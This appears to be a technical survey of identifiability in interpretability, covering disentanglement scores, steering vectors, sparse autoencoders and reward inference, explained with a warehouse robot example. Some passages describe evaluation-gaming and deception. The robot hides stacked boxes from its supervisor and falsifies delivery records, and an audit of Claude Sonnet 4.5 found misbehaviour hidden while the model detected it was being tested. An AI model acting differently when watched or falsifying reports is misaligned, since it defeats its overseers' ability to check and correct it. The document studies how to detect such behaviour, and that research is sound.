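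Suppose D and A are independent with variance 1, and a model recovers them rotated by 45 degrees, as u = (D + A)/√2 and v = (A − D)/√2. D and u both have variance 1 and their covariance is 1/√2, so their correlation is about 0.71. The other three correlations have the same absolute value, so either matching gives an MCC of 0.71.

A linear probe can recover D as (u − v)/√2 and A as (u + v)/√2 without error, so R² is 1. Each coordinate is equally important for both latents, so DCI-D is 0.

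All three scores are correct for the class they test. The MCC is the easiest to misread, because 0.71 is the lowest score any rotation of these two latents can get, yet it looks like a partial success. A rotation by an angle θ scores the larger of |cos θ| and |sin θ|. With four latents, a rotation that mixes them all equally scores 0.5, so the same MCC can mean different things in experiments with different numbers of latents.

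### Scoring encoders built by hand

When a trained model gets a surprising score, the fault may lie with the model or with the score. The researchers behind *Who Guards the Guardians?* removed this uncertainty by constructing their encoders instead of training them. They drew latents from a known distribution, applied a formula such as "mix all the latents linearly" or "keep only the first three", and scored the result. In most experiments they used 1,000 samples and five latents. They wanted a score to have four properties:

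- For a given encoder, it does not depend on how correlated the latents are.
- It is 1 if the encoder recovers every latent that can vary freely, and below 1 if any of these is missing.
- It does not change if the encoder gets extra coordinates but recovers the same latents equally well.
- It is about 0 for an encoder that outputs random numbers.

None of the scores they tested has all four. The paper also contradicts itself in places about which score fails which test.

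#### Correlated latents

Suppose an analyst recovers D + εA and A + εD, where ε is between 0 and 1. If D and A have variance 1 and correlation ρ, the MCC is

(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ).

With ε = 0.5, the score, which is the correlation between D and D + 0.5A, is 0.89 when the latents D and A are independent, 0.96 when their correlation is 0.6, and 0.99 when it is 0.9. The mixing is the same in all three cases, but the score rises because D and A become nearly equal, so D + 0.5A is close to 1.5D. Strong negative correlations between the latents also push the score towards 1. In the experiments, MCC reached 0.97 for a mixed encoder.

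DCI-D, by contrast, falls almost to zero under moderate mixing, so it hardly distinguishes a mixed encoder from a useless one. R² is stable, and the paper's checklist recommends it for correlated latents. But R² would be 1 for the mixed encoder at any of these correlations, so an analyst who switches to it no longer tests whether the encoder separates deliveries from approval.

#### Missing and extra coordinates

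In another test, the encoder kept some of ten latents perfectly and dropped the others. MCC stayed at 1.0 even when only one latent remained, because the researchers averaged only over matched pairs. An analyst can avoid this by counting each unmatched latent as zero, which would give 0.1 in the one-latent case. R² was proportional to the number of independent latents the encoder kept.

In the paper's main text and plotted results, DCI-D declines as latents disappear, but according to the overview figure's caption and a proposition in the appendix, it stays at 1. The proposition follows from the formula, because a latent that no coordinate predicts has no importance and so drops out of the average. The decline may come from the probe, since many tree-based methods rescale each latent's importances to add up to one, even if no coordinate predicts that latent.

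Dropping a latent loses no information if the others determine it. R² and DCI-D did not penalize the omission when one latent was the cube of another, but all the scores penalized it when a latent depended on two others together, as voltage depends on current and resistance. DCI-D can also penalize a perfect encoder if one latent is a function of another, because the probe can then use either coordinate to predict both latents.

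Extra coordinates cause different errors. An encoder might represent the direction a robot faces by its sine and cosine, which are both needed to determine the angle. MCC can use only one of them. Its score fell from about 0.85 with two coordinates per latent to about 0.65 with ten, although no information was missing. DCI-D stayed near 1 for these encoders, as it should, but for linearly mixed encoders it rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of coordinates per latent grew from 1.5 to ten. The overview caption describes R² as robust to extra coordinates, but in the detailed results it collapses for one type of nonlinear encoder, and the paper's summary table marks it as failing.

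#### Scores for pure noise

If a coordinate is random, its true correlation with every latent is zero. In a sample of n images, though, the measured correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. MCC looks for the largest correlations, and the largest of m such chance values is roughly

√(2 log m / n).

This gives an approximate noise floor for an encoder with many more coordinates than there are latents. The paper compares it with the scores of random encoders that have as many coordinates as latents:

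| Samples per coordinate (n/m) | Observed MCC | Approximate floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

An MCC of 0.83 for pure noise is alarming, but it may not carry over to other experiments. The table gives floors for ten coordinates and 10 to 100 samples. With ten coordinates and 20 samples, the largest of ten chance correlations averages only about 0.4, and the MCC can't exceed the average of these maxima. The 0.83 therefore probably reflects a smaller effective sample or some other difference in the set-up.

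The paper concludes that MCC is unreliable with fewer than about ten samples per coordinate. The formula doesn't support a rule based only on this ratio, because the number of coordinates, m, appears only inside a logarithm. With 1,000 coordinates and 2,000 samples, there are only two samples per coordinate, but the MCC floor is 0.08. For a language model with 4,096 coordinates and 400 samples, the floor is about 0.2.

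According to the overview caption, all the scores inflate on noise, but the same caption and the main text list R² as an exception. R² stayed near zero because chance relationships in the training data don't help a probe on held-out data. DCI-D rose moderately. A simple precaution is to score a random encoder with the same numbers of coordinates, latents and samples, and report its score next to the real encoder's. *Who Guards the Guardians?* comes with software for such tests.

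### A representation as a set of measuring instruments

*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) treats each recovered coordinate, or group of coordinates, as an instrument that measures some of the latents. A measurement model is a diagram with an arrow from each latent to every instrument that responds to it. An instrument measures a latent exclusively if its only incoming arrow is from that latent. The expected arrows can come from an identifiability theorem, the needs of a task or prior knowledge of the data.

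Their score, T-MEX (test-based measurement exclusivity), compares the expected arrows with those found in data. For each latent and each instrument, a statistical test checks whether the two are independent given all the other latents. If the test rejects independence, the analyst draws an arrow. T-MEX is the number of arrows that appear in only one of the two diagrams, so 0 is the best score. For the pair rotated by 45 degrees, the analyst expects two arrows and, with enough data, finds four, so T-MEX is 2.

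Holding the other latents fixed controls for correlation. If a coordinate equals D, approval may predict it well, because approval and deliveries rise together. But once the number of deliveries is known, approval adds no information, so the test finds no arrow from A. If the coordinate is D + 0.5A, it still changes with approval when D is fixed. Yao and colleagues argue that MCC misses such mixing, and state that it would reach 1 for a mixed pair. By the formula for D + εA and A + εD, MCC reaches 1 only in the limit of perfect correlation, but a score of 0.99 for a mixed pair would still be misleading.

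They tested T-MEX in a simulation where the task was to estimate the effect of one observed variable on another. A hidden variable Z₁ influenced both, so the estimate had to adjust for it using a recovered coordinate. They compared a fully trained model, a barely trained one, and a corrupted one that added 0.2Z₂ − 0.1Z₃ to the first model's coordinate:

| Model | T-MEX | R² for Z₁ | R² for Z₂ | R² for Z₃ |
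|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Barely trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Corrupted | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

T-MEX ranks the fully trained coordinate first, and the error in the estimated effect followed the T-MEX ranking rather than the R² ranking. An analyst with only the R² values might think the corrupted coordinate was the purest, because that coordinate predicts the two unwanted latents worst. The fully trained coordinate predicts them well only because they are correlated with Z₁.

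A second test used videos of ants from a randomized experiment on whether exposure to a pathogen changes how much the ants groom one another. The researchers trained 2,400 classifiers to detect grooming and kept those with an accuracy above 80 percent. Some of these classifiers' predictions still depended on the exposure once the true behaviour was known. These classifiers had significantly larger errors in the estimated effect (p = 0.0047), so high accuracy did not ensure a good estimate.

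### What T-MEX leaves open

T-MEX checks that a coordinate responds only to its own latent, but not that it captures everything about that latent. A coordinate that records only whether approval is above 5 depends on A alone, so it can get a perfect score. T-MEX also doesn't check units. If an analyst recovers 2D and 3A and treats them as D and A, she will overestimate the effect of one delivery on approval by a factor of 1.5, even though both coordinates are exclusive.

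The score also counts arrows without measuring their strength. A trace of approval in the deliveries coordinate adds as much to the score as an equal mixture of the two, if there are enough data to detect it. With too few data, the test may miss real arrows. Even a correct representation of three latents, with three expected arrows and six expected gaps, will not always score 0. If the tests give false alarms for 5 percent of gaps and miss 10 percent of real arrows, its average score is 6 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.6. According to Yao and colleagues, Shah and Peters showed in 2020 that when the variable held fixed is continuous, no test can limit false alarms and also detect every kind of dependence.

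T-MEX avoids some of the failures of the other scores. A random encoder scores badly because the expected arrows are missing. T-MEX also penalizes a dropped latent, provided the expected diagram includes an instrument for it. But if one latent is an exact function of the others, fixing the others fixes it too, and the test can't detect its arrow even when the encoder is perfect. *Who Guards the Guardians?* rates T-MEX as failing on missing and extra coordinates, and as partly successful on correlation and noise. It also describes T-MEX as measuring responses to interventions, although Yao and colleagues compute it from ordinary samples.

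A recovered causal graph needs its own score, usually the number of arrows that differ from the true graph. Yao and colleagues show that this number can be zero even when the latents are wrong. They simulated 100 models in which one of three coordinates mixed two latents, and a standard algorithm still found the correct graph in 77 of them.

### Which score supports which claim

| Claim | Score | What else to check |
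|---|---|---|
| The coordinates contain all the latents, perhaps mixed linearly | R² from a linear probe | That the probe does well on held-out data |
| A group of coordinates contains everything about a group of latents | R² from a nonlinear probe that uses only that group | T-MEX, to see whether other latents affect the group |
| Each latent has its own coordinate, up to order, sign and scale | MCC with Pearson correlations | That the latents are nearly independent, none is missing, and a random encoder scores much lower |
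| Each latent has its own coordinate, up to a continuous function | MCC with Spearman correlations | The same |
| Each coordinate depends on one latent, which may have several coordinates | DCI-D | The score of a mixed encoder of the same size |
| A coordinate responds only to the intended latent, although the latents are correlated | T-MEX | R² from a nonlinear probe, to see whether the coordinate covers the latent |
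| The causal graph is correct | Number of wrong arrows | A score for the latents themselves |

Every score in the table requires the true values of the latents, or labels that stand in for them. An encoder that recovers u and v has an MCC of 0.71 if D and A are the true latents, and 1 if u and v are. When both models fit the images equally well, we can't tell from the images which score is right.

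An analyst without labels can still train a model twice and compute the MCC between the two sets of coordinates. This measures only what Nelson and colleagues call statistical identifiability, since both runs could recover the same blend of deliveries and approval. She could rely on a theorem instead, but its assumptions may be just as hard to check. For example, Nelson and colleagues cite a contrastive learning theorem that assumes the altered copies of an image vary equally in every latent direction. Nobody can verify this without access to the true latents.

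Simulations provide the true values, but the analyst must label real images, and T-MEX requires more labels than the other scores do. To test whether a coordinate measures deliveries exclusively, she must label each image with the number of parcels and every other latent that might affect the coordinate.

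## Detecting and steering a goal: how much must be identified

An analyst may not need to recover every latent if she only wants to know whether a robot is currently seeking approval, or to make it seek approval less. The acceptable ambiguities differ between these two tasks.

Suppose the robot's controller is a neural network, and the analyst can read its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a decision. At any moment the controller gives each possible goal a weight between 0 and 1. Let W_D be the weight on deliveries and W_A the weight on approval. To detect approval-seeking, she needs a rule for deciding whether W_A is above, say, 0.5. To steer the robot away from approval, she needs a change to the activations that lowers W_A without changing W_D.

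The position paper by Joshi and colleagues proposes a minimal equivalence class for each of three tasks:

| Task | Proposed class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Binary classification | Affine | Flat boundaries stay flat |
| Steering | Block | A concept may occupy several dimensions |
| Knowledge editing | Component-wise | The edit needs individual elements |

They leave it to future experiments to find the weakest class that is enough for reliable steering or editing, but some of the answer follows from the definitions.

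### What each task tolerates

A linear probe can learn the rule "W_A is above 0.5" from labelled examples, whichever of the affinely equivalent models the analyst has recovered, because affine changes keep flat boundaries flat.

Detection does not strictly require affine recovery. Any invertible change keeps the two groups of activations apart, and a flexible enough classifier can learn a curved boundary, though it will usually need more labels. But component-wise recovery is not always enough for a linear probe. If the analyst wants to know whether W_A exceeds W_D but has recovered W_A² and W_D, the boundary between the two cases is a curve. Joshi and colleagues call component-wise identification the strongest guarantee, one that subsumes the others. That is true if only order and scale are unknown, but not if each coordinate may have passed through its own curved function.

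Recovering a block is enough for steering only if everything in the block should move together. Suppose the block contains both weights, and the analyst's coordinates are W_D + W_A and W_A − W_D. If she lowers the second by 0.4 and holds the first fixed, W_A falls by 0.2 but W_D rises by 0.2. Another equivalent model would produce a different side effect. She can make the robot care less about both goals by replacing the whole block with its values from a moment when both weights were low. This doesn't change the robot's concern for its battery if the theorem also guarantees that this concern is separate from the block.

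A little supervision can matter more than the class. If the activations are a linear function of the weights, two states that differ only in W_A are enough to steer it, because subtracting one activation vector from the other gives the displacement that changes W_A alone. An analyst with affine recovery and one such pair can therefore steer W_A, while an analyst with block recovery and no pair cannot. She still has to find the right strength by watching the robot, because without known units she can't tell how much a given shift changes W_A.

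Knowledge editing changes one stored fact, such as the robot's daily quota. Component-wise recovery lets the analyst change the quota's coordinate without changing the others. Because she doesn't know the coordinate's scale, she can't enter a new quota directly as a number, but she can copy the coordinate's value from a state in which the robot has that quota.

### The best detector is rarely the best handle

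Even in an affine model, the direction that reads a quantity can differ from the direction that changes it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much this matters in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared directions of the form

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ.

Here Δμ is the difference between the average activations for two labels, such as true and false answers, and Σ describes how activations vary among texts with the same label. The vector w_λ is close to the best linear probe when λ is small and approaches Δμ as λ grows.

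Detecting a goal and steering it can require different directions. Suppose the warehouse's brightness affects two activations equally, and W_A affects only the first. The best probe for W_A subtracts the second activation from the first to cancel the brightness. The mean difference leaves out the second activation, because average brightness is the same whether or not the robot seeks approval. Adding the mean difference therefore changes only W_A, while adding the probe direction also changes the brightness that the activations represent.

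Stronger steering changes a model's output more overall, so Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that changed the models' predictions on neutral sentences equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing. The exact best direction for steering was less consistent. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56 percent more strongly than the mean difference, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the same kind of text was used for both probing and steering.

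They also carried directions from one model to another, using a linear map fitted to neutral text. Probes kept 81 to 91 percent of their above-chance performance. In 11 of 12 pairs of models, the mean difference kept a smaller share of its steering effect than the probe kept of its performance, though only three pairs gave a clear result under the researchers' preset thresholds. If an exact invertible linear map related the models, both kinds of direction would transfer perfectly, so these losses come from differences that a linear map does not capture, and detection seems to tolerate those differences better than steering does.

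### An angle of 83 degrees

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, report a larger gap in Gemma 2-2B-it, a small language model. They asked it questions about 50 real entities and 50 invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From the fifth layer onwards, a linear probe separated the two groups perfectly, yet the model made up answers for about 70 percent of the invented entities.

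They built a detection direction by subtracting the model's output weights for confident first words, such as "Paris", from those for cautious ones, such as "Unfortunately". They built a refusal direction the same way, subtracting the weights for words such as "Yes" from those for words such as "cannot". The two directions were about 83 degrees apart (cosine 0.12). A detection direction built from activations was also nearly at right angles to the refusal direction, and adding this detection direction to the activations made the model refuse less often.

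For output format, by contrast, a single direction was enough for both detection and steering. When asked for JSON data, the model always wrapped it in extra formatting marks. This direction distinguished wrapped from unwrapped output, and adding it removed the marks in every test, while none of 100 random directions did.

The angles of zero for format and 83 degrees for hallucination aren't comparable, because Galeone and colleagues used the same vector to detect and to control format. When they built a format detector separately from activations, it too was nearly at right angles to the vector that controlled format. Two almost perfect detectors of invented entities were also about 83 degrees apart. They conclude that many directions can detect the same thing, and that the angle doesn't predict whether a behaviour can be steered. They propose checking whether the direction that controls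 a behaviour also detects it. As a detector, the controlling direction scored about 1 for format and 0.7 for hallucination, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

They still treat the small positive cosine, which ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models, as a real regularity, because unrelated directions would give about 0.02. However, their two word lists overlap. "I" counts in favour of both directions, "The" counts against both, and "It" counts for detection and against refusal. If the output weights for different words were equally long and at right angles to each other, this overlap alone would give a cosine of

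(1/20) / √(0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.11.

Real output weights are not so tidy, but the regularity may owe a lot to the choice of words.

Galeone and colleagues then rotated the detection direction 15 degrees towards refusal and added it to the activations. Refusals rose from 40 to 73 percent for obviously invented entities and from 13 to 60 percent for plausible ones, with one false alarm among 55 real questions. The rotated direction therefore works, but these results don't show that the rotation mattered. In an earlier test on 20 invented entities, refusal rates were between 80 and 90 percent at every angle from 0 to 90 degrees.

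### Many vectors with one effect

If many directions can detect a goal, many may also be able to change it. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that no behavioural test can single out one of them. When we add a small multiple α of a vector v to the activations, the scores of the possible next words change by approximately αJv, where J is a matrix of derivatives. If J maps another vector v₀ to zero, then

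J(v + v₀) = Jv,

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. The argument holds only for small changes. J also differs from prompt to prompt, so v₀ has to make no difference on every prompt, and the proof does not establish that such a vector exists.

The experiments steered two language models towards five traits, including politeness and truthfulness. Each steering vector was the average difference between activations for 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 barely changed the results. The average effect of this change, measured by Cohen's d (the gap between two averages in units of their spread), was 0.12 for one model and 0.13 for the other, below the usual threshold of 0.2 for a small effect. This is weak evidence for large equivalence classes, because a random direction among thousands will usually do little, especially if it is short compared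 with the steering vector.

A second experiment compared the steering vectors with others extracted by principal component analysis. The cosines between the two kinds of vector ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their effects differed by a Cohen's d of at most about 0.25. In one case, two vectors for sentiment pointed in largely opposite directions and had nearly the same effect. But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the method could have returned the reverse of its vector. If both the vector and its reverse match the original in effect, the most likely explanation is that none of the three had much effect. Comparing two steered outputs with each other can't rule this out.

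If the theoretical point is right and many vectors have the same effect, the analyst can steer equally well with any of them. But this undermines the claim that her vector is the network's "approval direction", because that is true of at most one of them. Two vectors that lower approval-seeking equally may also affect deliveries differently, so she has to check that their whole effect is the same, not just the intended part.

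### Extracting features without labels

So far the analyst has known which goal to look for. If she doesn't, she can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for candidates without labels. An SAE rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called a dictionary. The weight on each direction is a feature, and researchers hope each feature corresponds to one concept.

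Different training runs often find different features. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, point out that an instruction such as "switch this concept off" then changes the activations differently in each run. They also give an abstract example that shows how detection can fail, which can be adapted to the warehouse robot. Suppose an indicator in the robot's network is on half the time. In one model, it is on exactly when the robot is seeking approval. In another, the robot seeks approval only a quarter of the time. The indicator is on in all of those cases and in a third of the others, so it is still on half the time (1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2). Both models fit the data, but when the indicator is on, the robot is certainly seeking approval under the first model and has only a 50 percent chance of doing so under the second.

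The second model has a source of noise that the first lacks. Squires and Ravikumar prove that if all the allowed models share the same final source of noise, and some further conditions hold, the remaining ambiguity is an intersection of two sets, as in Xi and Bloem-Reddy's theorem for noiseless models.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that even a dictionary that stays the same in every run may not be enough to determine which features are active. For example, suppose a dictionary has the direction (1, 0) for deliveries, (0, 1) for approval and (0.71, 0.71) for "performance". The activation (1, 1) is either one unit of deliveries plus one of approval, or 1.41 units of performance. If the autoencoder may use up to two features, both descriptions are allowed. An analyst who monitors the approval feature will notice the goal in a run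 that uses the first description and miss it in a run that uses the second.

To prevent this, Nelson and colleagues require directions that occur together in the data, or in any two examples combined, to be nearly at right angles. The three directions above fail this condition because they lie in one plane. If no two features always occur together and the reconstruction is accurate enough, the features are nearly identifiable up to order and sign. This is only statistical identifiability, which means that training runs agree, so a feature may still blend several concepts.

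### Learning from differences

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) obtains a stronger guarantee by training on differences between paired texts. The texts in a pair may differ in several unknown concepts, but not in every concept. The method explains each difference with as few concept changes as possible.

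For example, suppose that B, D and A are encoded linearly, and that a third of the pairs change B and D, a third change B and A, and a third change D and A. Each pair then changes two of the true coordinates. If the analyst replaces D with D + A, that coordinate also changes in the pairs where only B and A do, so the average number of changed coordinates rises from 2 to 7/3. Choosing the sparsest explanation therefore rules out the mixture. In general, for each concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged must together change every other concept, a condition much like Zheng and colleagues' structural diversity.

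When its assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees recovery of the changes up to order and scale, and each column of the decoder is a vector that steers one concept. Without the sparsity step, the changes are recovered only up to a linear transformation, so each vector may change every concept. The scale may be negative, so the analyst doesn't know in advance whether a vector raises or lowers approval-seeking, but she can find out by applying it.

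The researchers measured the MCC of several methods on activations from Gemma-2-2B:

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Existing SAE | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy (flattering the user) | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The new method clearly helped with the simple correlated concepts, where its assumptions are most plausible. For sycophancy and refusal, which are closer to what someone monitoring an AI system wants to find, using labels helped much more than changing the autoencoder.

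Higher MCC scores generally went with steering vectors that were closer to the right direction. But when the autoencoder had more coordinates than there were concepts, steering accuracy rose while the MCC fell substantially. A representation can therefore become better for steering while moving further from the ideal of one coordinate per concept.

### Separate features that do not steer separately

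In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether features that look separate can be changed separately. They generated about 380,000 sentences with four known concepts (voice, tense, sentiment and subject area) and trained several kinds of autoencoder on activations from two small language models. Most features responded to only one concept, but each concept was usually spread over about ten features.

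They then set the feature that best matched each concept to five times its highest normal value and measured what changed with probes on the network's last layer. Their selectivity score divides the effect on the intended concept by the total effect on all the values of the other concepts. For sparse shift autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, with nearly uncorrelated concepts, the average score was 0.37 and the best feature scored 0.80. At the average score, the side effects added up to nearly three times the intended effect, though each of the seven to nine unintended changes was, on average, only about a third as large as the intended one.

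High separation scores did not predict this because they measure how the features respond to sentences, whereas steering depends on what the rest of the network does with a feature. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work by Arad and others, which found almost no overlap between the features that detect a concept in the input and those that control it in the output. In Shu and colleagues' terms, a feature can be consistent without being restrictive.

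Steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. This additivity does not show that the features are independent, because any two directions have additive effects if the rest of the network is roughly linear. For example, if one vector raises W_D and W_A by 0.1 each and another raises only W_A by 0.2, using both raises W_D by 0.1 and W_A by 0.3. The effects add exactly, even though the first vector changes two goals.

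Some side effects, however, occur even when the goals have been separated correctly. If a robot seeks approval only because approval leads to more deliveries, lowering its interest in deliveries should also lower its interest in approval. An analyst who demands that nothing else change would reject this correct intervention. She needs to know which goals depend on which others before she can judge the side effects.

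### Is success on a task enough?

Some researchers doubt that identification should be the aim. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, argues that researchers should judge their methods by success on proxy tasks. A proxy task can be measured on today's models and tracks a goal the researchers care about, such as catching a future model that deceives its developers. A proxy is good if succeeding at it would convince them that they had come closer to that goal.

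The team reached this view partly by working on SAEs for much of 2024. It found that better reconstruction scores were a poor guide to whether the features were useful, and it learned more from proxy tasks. For example, it expected probes built on a few SAE features to work better than ordinary probes on new kinds of data, but they mostly did not. The team still recommends SAEs for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but prefers labelled data when researchers know what they want to find.

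Its main example of success is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0 percent, apparently because it detected that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8 percent. They derived their best vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, with a very incomplete understanding of the model.

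Joshi and colleagues reply in their position paper that success on a proxy justifies a broader conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail elsewhere. They see the disappointing SAE probes as an example, because the training data had not determined which features would carry over. Researchers can use an identifiability theorem to work out which assumption to check and what kind of failure to expect if it is false.

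For example, suppose the analyst's proxy task is to stop the robot from stacking empty boxes where the supervisor can see them. One steering vector lowers W_A, and another makes the robot believe that nobody is watching. Both stop the stacking, so both pass. Later the robot discovers that it can falsify the delivery records, which the supervisor reads in the evening. The first vector still works, but the second does not, because falsifying the records succeeds whether or not anyone is watching. The proxy results therefore did not determine which vector would keep working.

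The audit of Sonnet 4.5 raises a similar question. Subtracting the vector may have revealed how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, or it may have directly made the model behave worse. DeepMind's team describes ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty. One check would be to subtract the same vector in situations the model already takes to be real. If misbehaviour rises there too, subtracting the vector does more than remove the model's awareness of being tested.

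Joshi and colleagues are right about the logic, but their reply does not show that researchers need a theorem. Nobody can easily verify that a large language model encodes all the relevant concepts linearly, or that every concept varies in the required way. Nanda and colleagues also warn that a lie detector might do very well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, and they advise testing methods on different data. The box-stacking analyst could discover the second vector's weakness by following that advice, without proving anything about identifiability.

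Identifiability adds a way to choose the next test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends showing the whole equivalence class instead of one arbitrary member. The analyst could collect several vectors that stop the stacking and try them all on the delivery records. If they all prevent the falsification, she has some reason to trust any of them, although a vector she hasn't tried might still fail. If their effects on the records differ, she can use that difference, which the first proxy could not detect, to choose between them.

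## Verifying what a model's goal is: how much must be identified

An analyst who wants to detect approval-seeking needs only a reading that is usually right. She needs more if the warehouse manager wants her to verify that the robot pursues deliveries. That claim has several parts, and if one is false, an ambiguity specific to that part can keep her from noticing.

| Part of the claim | A robot for which it is false | Ambiguity that would hide this |
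|---|---|---|
| The robot pursues deliveries | It pursues approval, which has always risen with deliveries | Mixing of D and A |
| It pursues nothing else of weight | It also hoards charge | Partial recovery that leaves out B |
| It seeks deliveries and does not avoid them | It wants as few as possible | Unknown sign |
| Its trade-offs are as described | It annoys the supervisor for one extra parcel, when the description says a hundred | Unknown unit or increasing function |
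| All this holds in situations not yet seen | It pursues something that matched deliveries only in the old warehouse | Rewards that agree only in the old warehouse |

The analyst can check the second part, that the robot cares about nothing else, even if the other latents are heavily mixed together, as long as D has its own coordinate. She compares options with equal deliveries, as in the earlier test for approval. If the robot is always indifferent between them, nothing else matters to it, provided that every other latent varies in her tests. If the supervisor is in the same mood throughout, for example, she can't tell whether the robot cares about approval.

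The robot's controller must also use the variable, and a probe alone cannot show that it does. Changing the activations and watching the behaviour is a better test, but as Joshi and colleagues point out, it shows only that the change is enough to alter the behaviour. Another pathway may have the same effect. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they found that readers could take about half to mean more than the evidence supported.

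### Rewards inferred from behaviour

The manager might hope to learn the goal by watching the robot for long enough. Skalse and colleagues work out what unlimited observation would reveal about an agent that follows a Boltzmann rule, choosing an action more often the better its expected return. Its behaviour determines the reward function up to two kinds of change. One is potential shaping, which moves reward between steps. The other, which they call S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of a single action. It allows any new reward function R₂ that gives every action the same average reward as R₁ did:

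Σ τ(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′) = Σ τ(s′ | s, a) R₁(s, a, s′),

where τ(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the sums run over all s′.

An example with two states is enough to show both changes. The state records whether a robot delivered or dropped its last parcel. At each step, the robot can carry the next parcel across a slippery floor, which succeeds half the time, or wait, which leaves the state unchanged. The discount rate γ is 0.5.

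| Last parcel | What happens next | Original reward | After shaping | After redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | Carries and delivers | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Delivered | Carries and drops | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Delivered | Waits | 4 | 14 | 4 |
| Dropped | Carries and delivers | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Dropped | Carries and drops | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Dropped | Waits | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The shaped function uses Φ = −20 for "delivered" and Φ = 0 for "dropped". It rewards each delivery one step late and doubles the reward to offset the discount. Waiting after a delivery earns 14 rather than 24, which keeps the robot from gaining twice from one parcel. The redistributed function rewards dropping parcels.

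Under all three functions, carrying yields exactly 1 more than waiting when future rewards are included, so with β = 1 the robot carries 73 percent of the time. A robot that earns its reward by delivering parcels behaves identically to one that earns it by dropping them. The manager therefore can't tell from behaviour whether a robot seeks or avoids deliveries, even though she knows exactly how behaviour depends on reward.

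If she knows only which actions are optimal, the ambiguity is even greater. Waiting could be worth 4.9 or −100, since carrying would be better either way.

If the manager only wants to predict what the robot will do on the same floor, it doesn't matter which of the three functions is correct, because all three lead to the same choices there.

### A repaired floor

Suppose she has the floor repaired, and 90 percent of carried parcels now arrive. Carrying then earns an average of 9 under the original reward but only 1 under the redistributed one, which is less than the 4 for waiting. The first robot will therefore mostly carry parcels, while the second will mostly wait. If the floor gets worse instead and only 10 percent arrive, the second robot will mostly carry parcels, even though it will drop about 90 percent of them.

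Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues generalizes this example. Choose any number you like for each action whose outcome probabilities have changed. Some reward function fits all the old behaviour and gives the action exactly that average reward in the new environment. To see why, let x be the reward for delivering a parcel and y the reward for dropping it. We need

0.5x + 0.5y = 5 and 0.9x + 0.1y = L,

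where L is the chosen number. The two lists of probabilities differ and each adds up to one, so neither is a multiple of the other, and the equations have a solution for every L. For L = −100, the solution is x = −126.25 and y = 136.25.

Because the theorem puts no limit on the size of the rewards, it makes the problem look worse than it often is. If the repair had raised the success rate only from 50 to 51 percent, and the manager knew that x and y were between 0 and 10, the average reward for carrying would still be between 4.9 and 5.1.

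The result also requires that rewards can depend on the next state. If the reward can depend only on the current state and the action, carrying has a single reward of 5 whatever happens to the parcel, and there is nothing to redistribute. Many researchers define rewards this way. Skalse and colleagues warn that the assumption may be false, and for this robot it would be. An analyst who made this assumption would conclude that the robot values carrying for its own sake, and would wrongly predict that the original robot keeps carrying parcels when only 10 percent arrive.

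A better remedy is to watch the robot on both floors. If the other rewards are known, behaviour on the repaired floor supplies the second equation with L = 9, and the only solution is x = 10 and y = 0. As with anchors, two data sources together can leave less ambiguity than either alone. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 result by Cao and others that data from several environments can do this for rewards. The choice of environment also matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with two grid worlds in which a reward learned in the first works in both, but one learned in the second can fail in the first.

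The analyst also has to know what the robot believes. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a model of the world. A robot that mostly waits on the repaired floor may want to drop parcels, or it may want to deliver them but wrongly believe that only 10 percent will arrive. In either case, it expects carrying to earn 1.

*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) measures this ambiguity by inferring a probability distribution over a language model's possible reward functions, instead of a single function, and narrowing the distribution in rounds. But the method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features fixed in advance, so it can't find a goal that those features don't capture.

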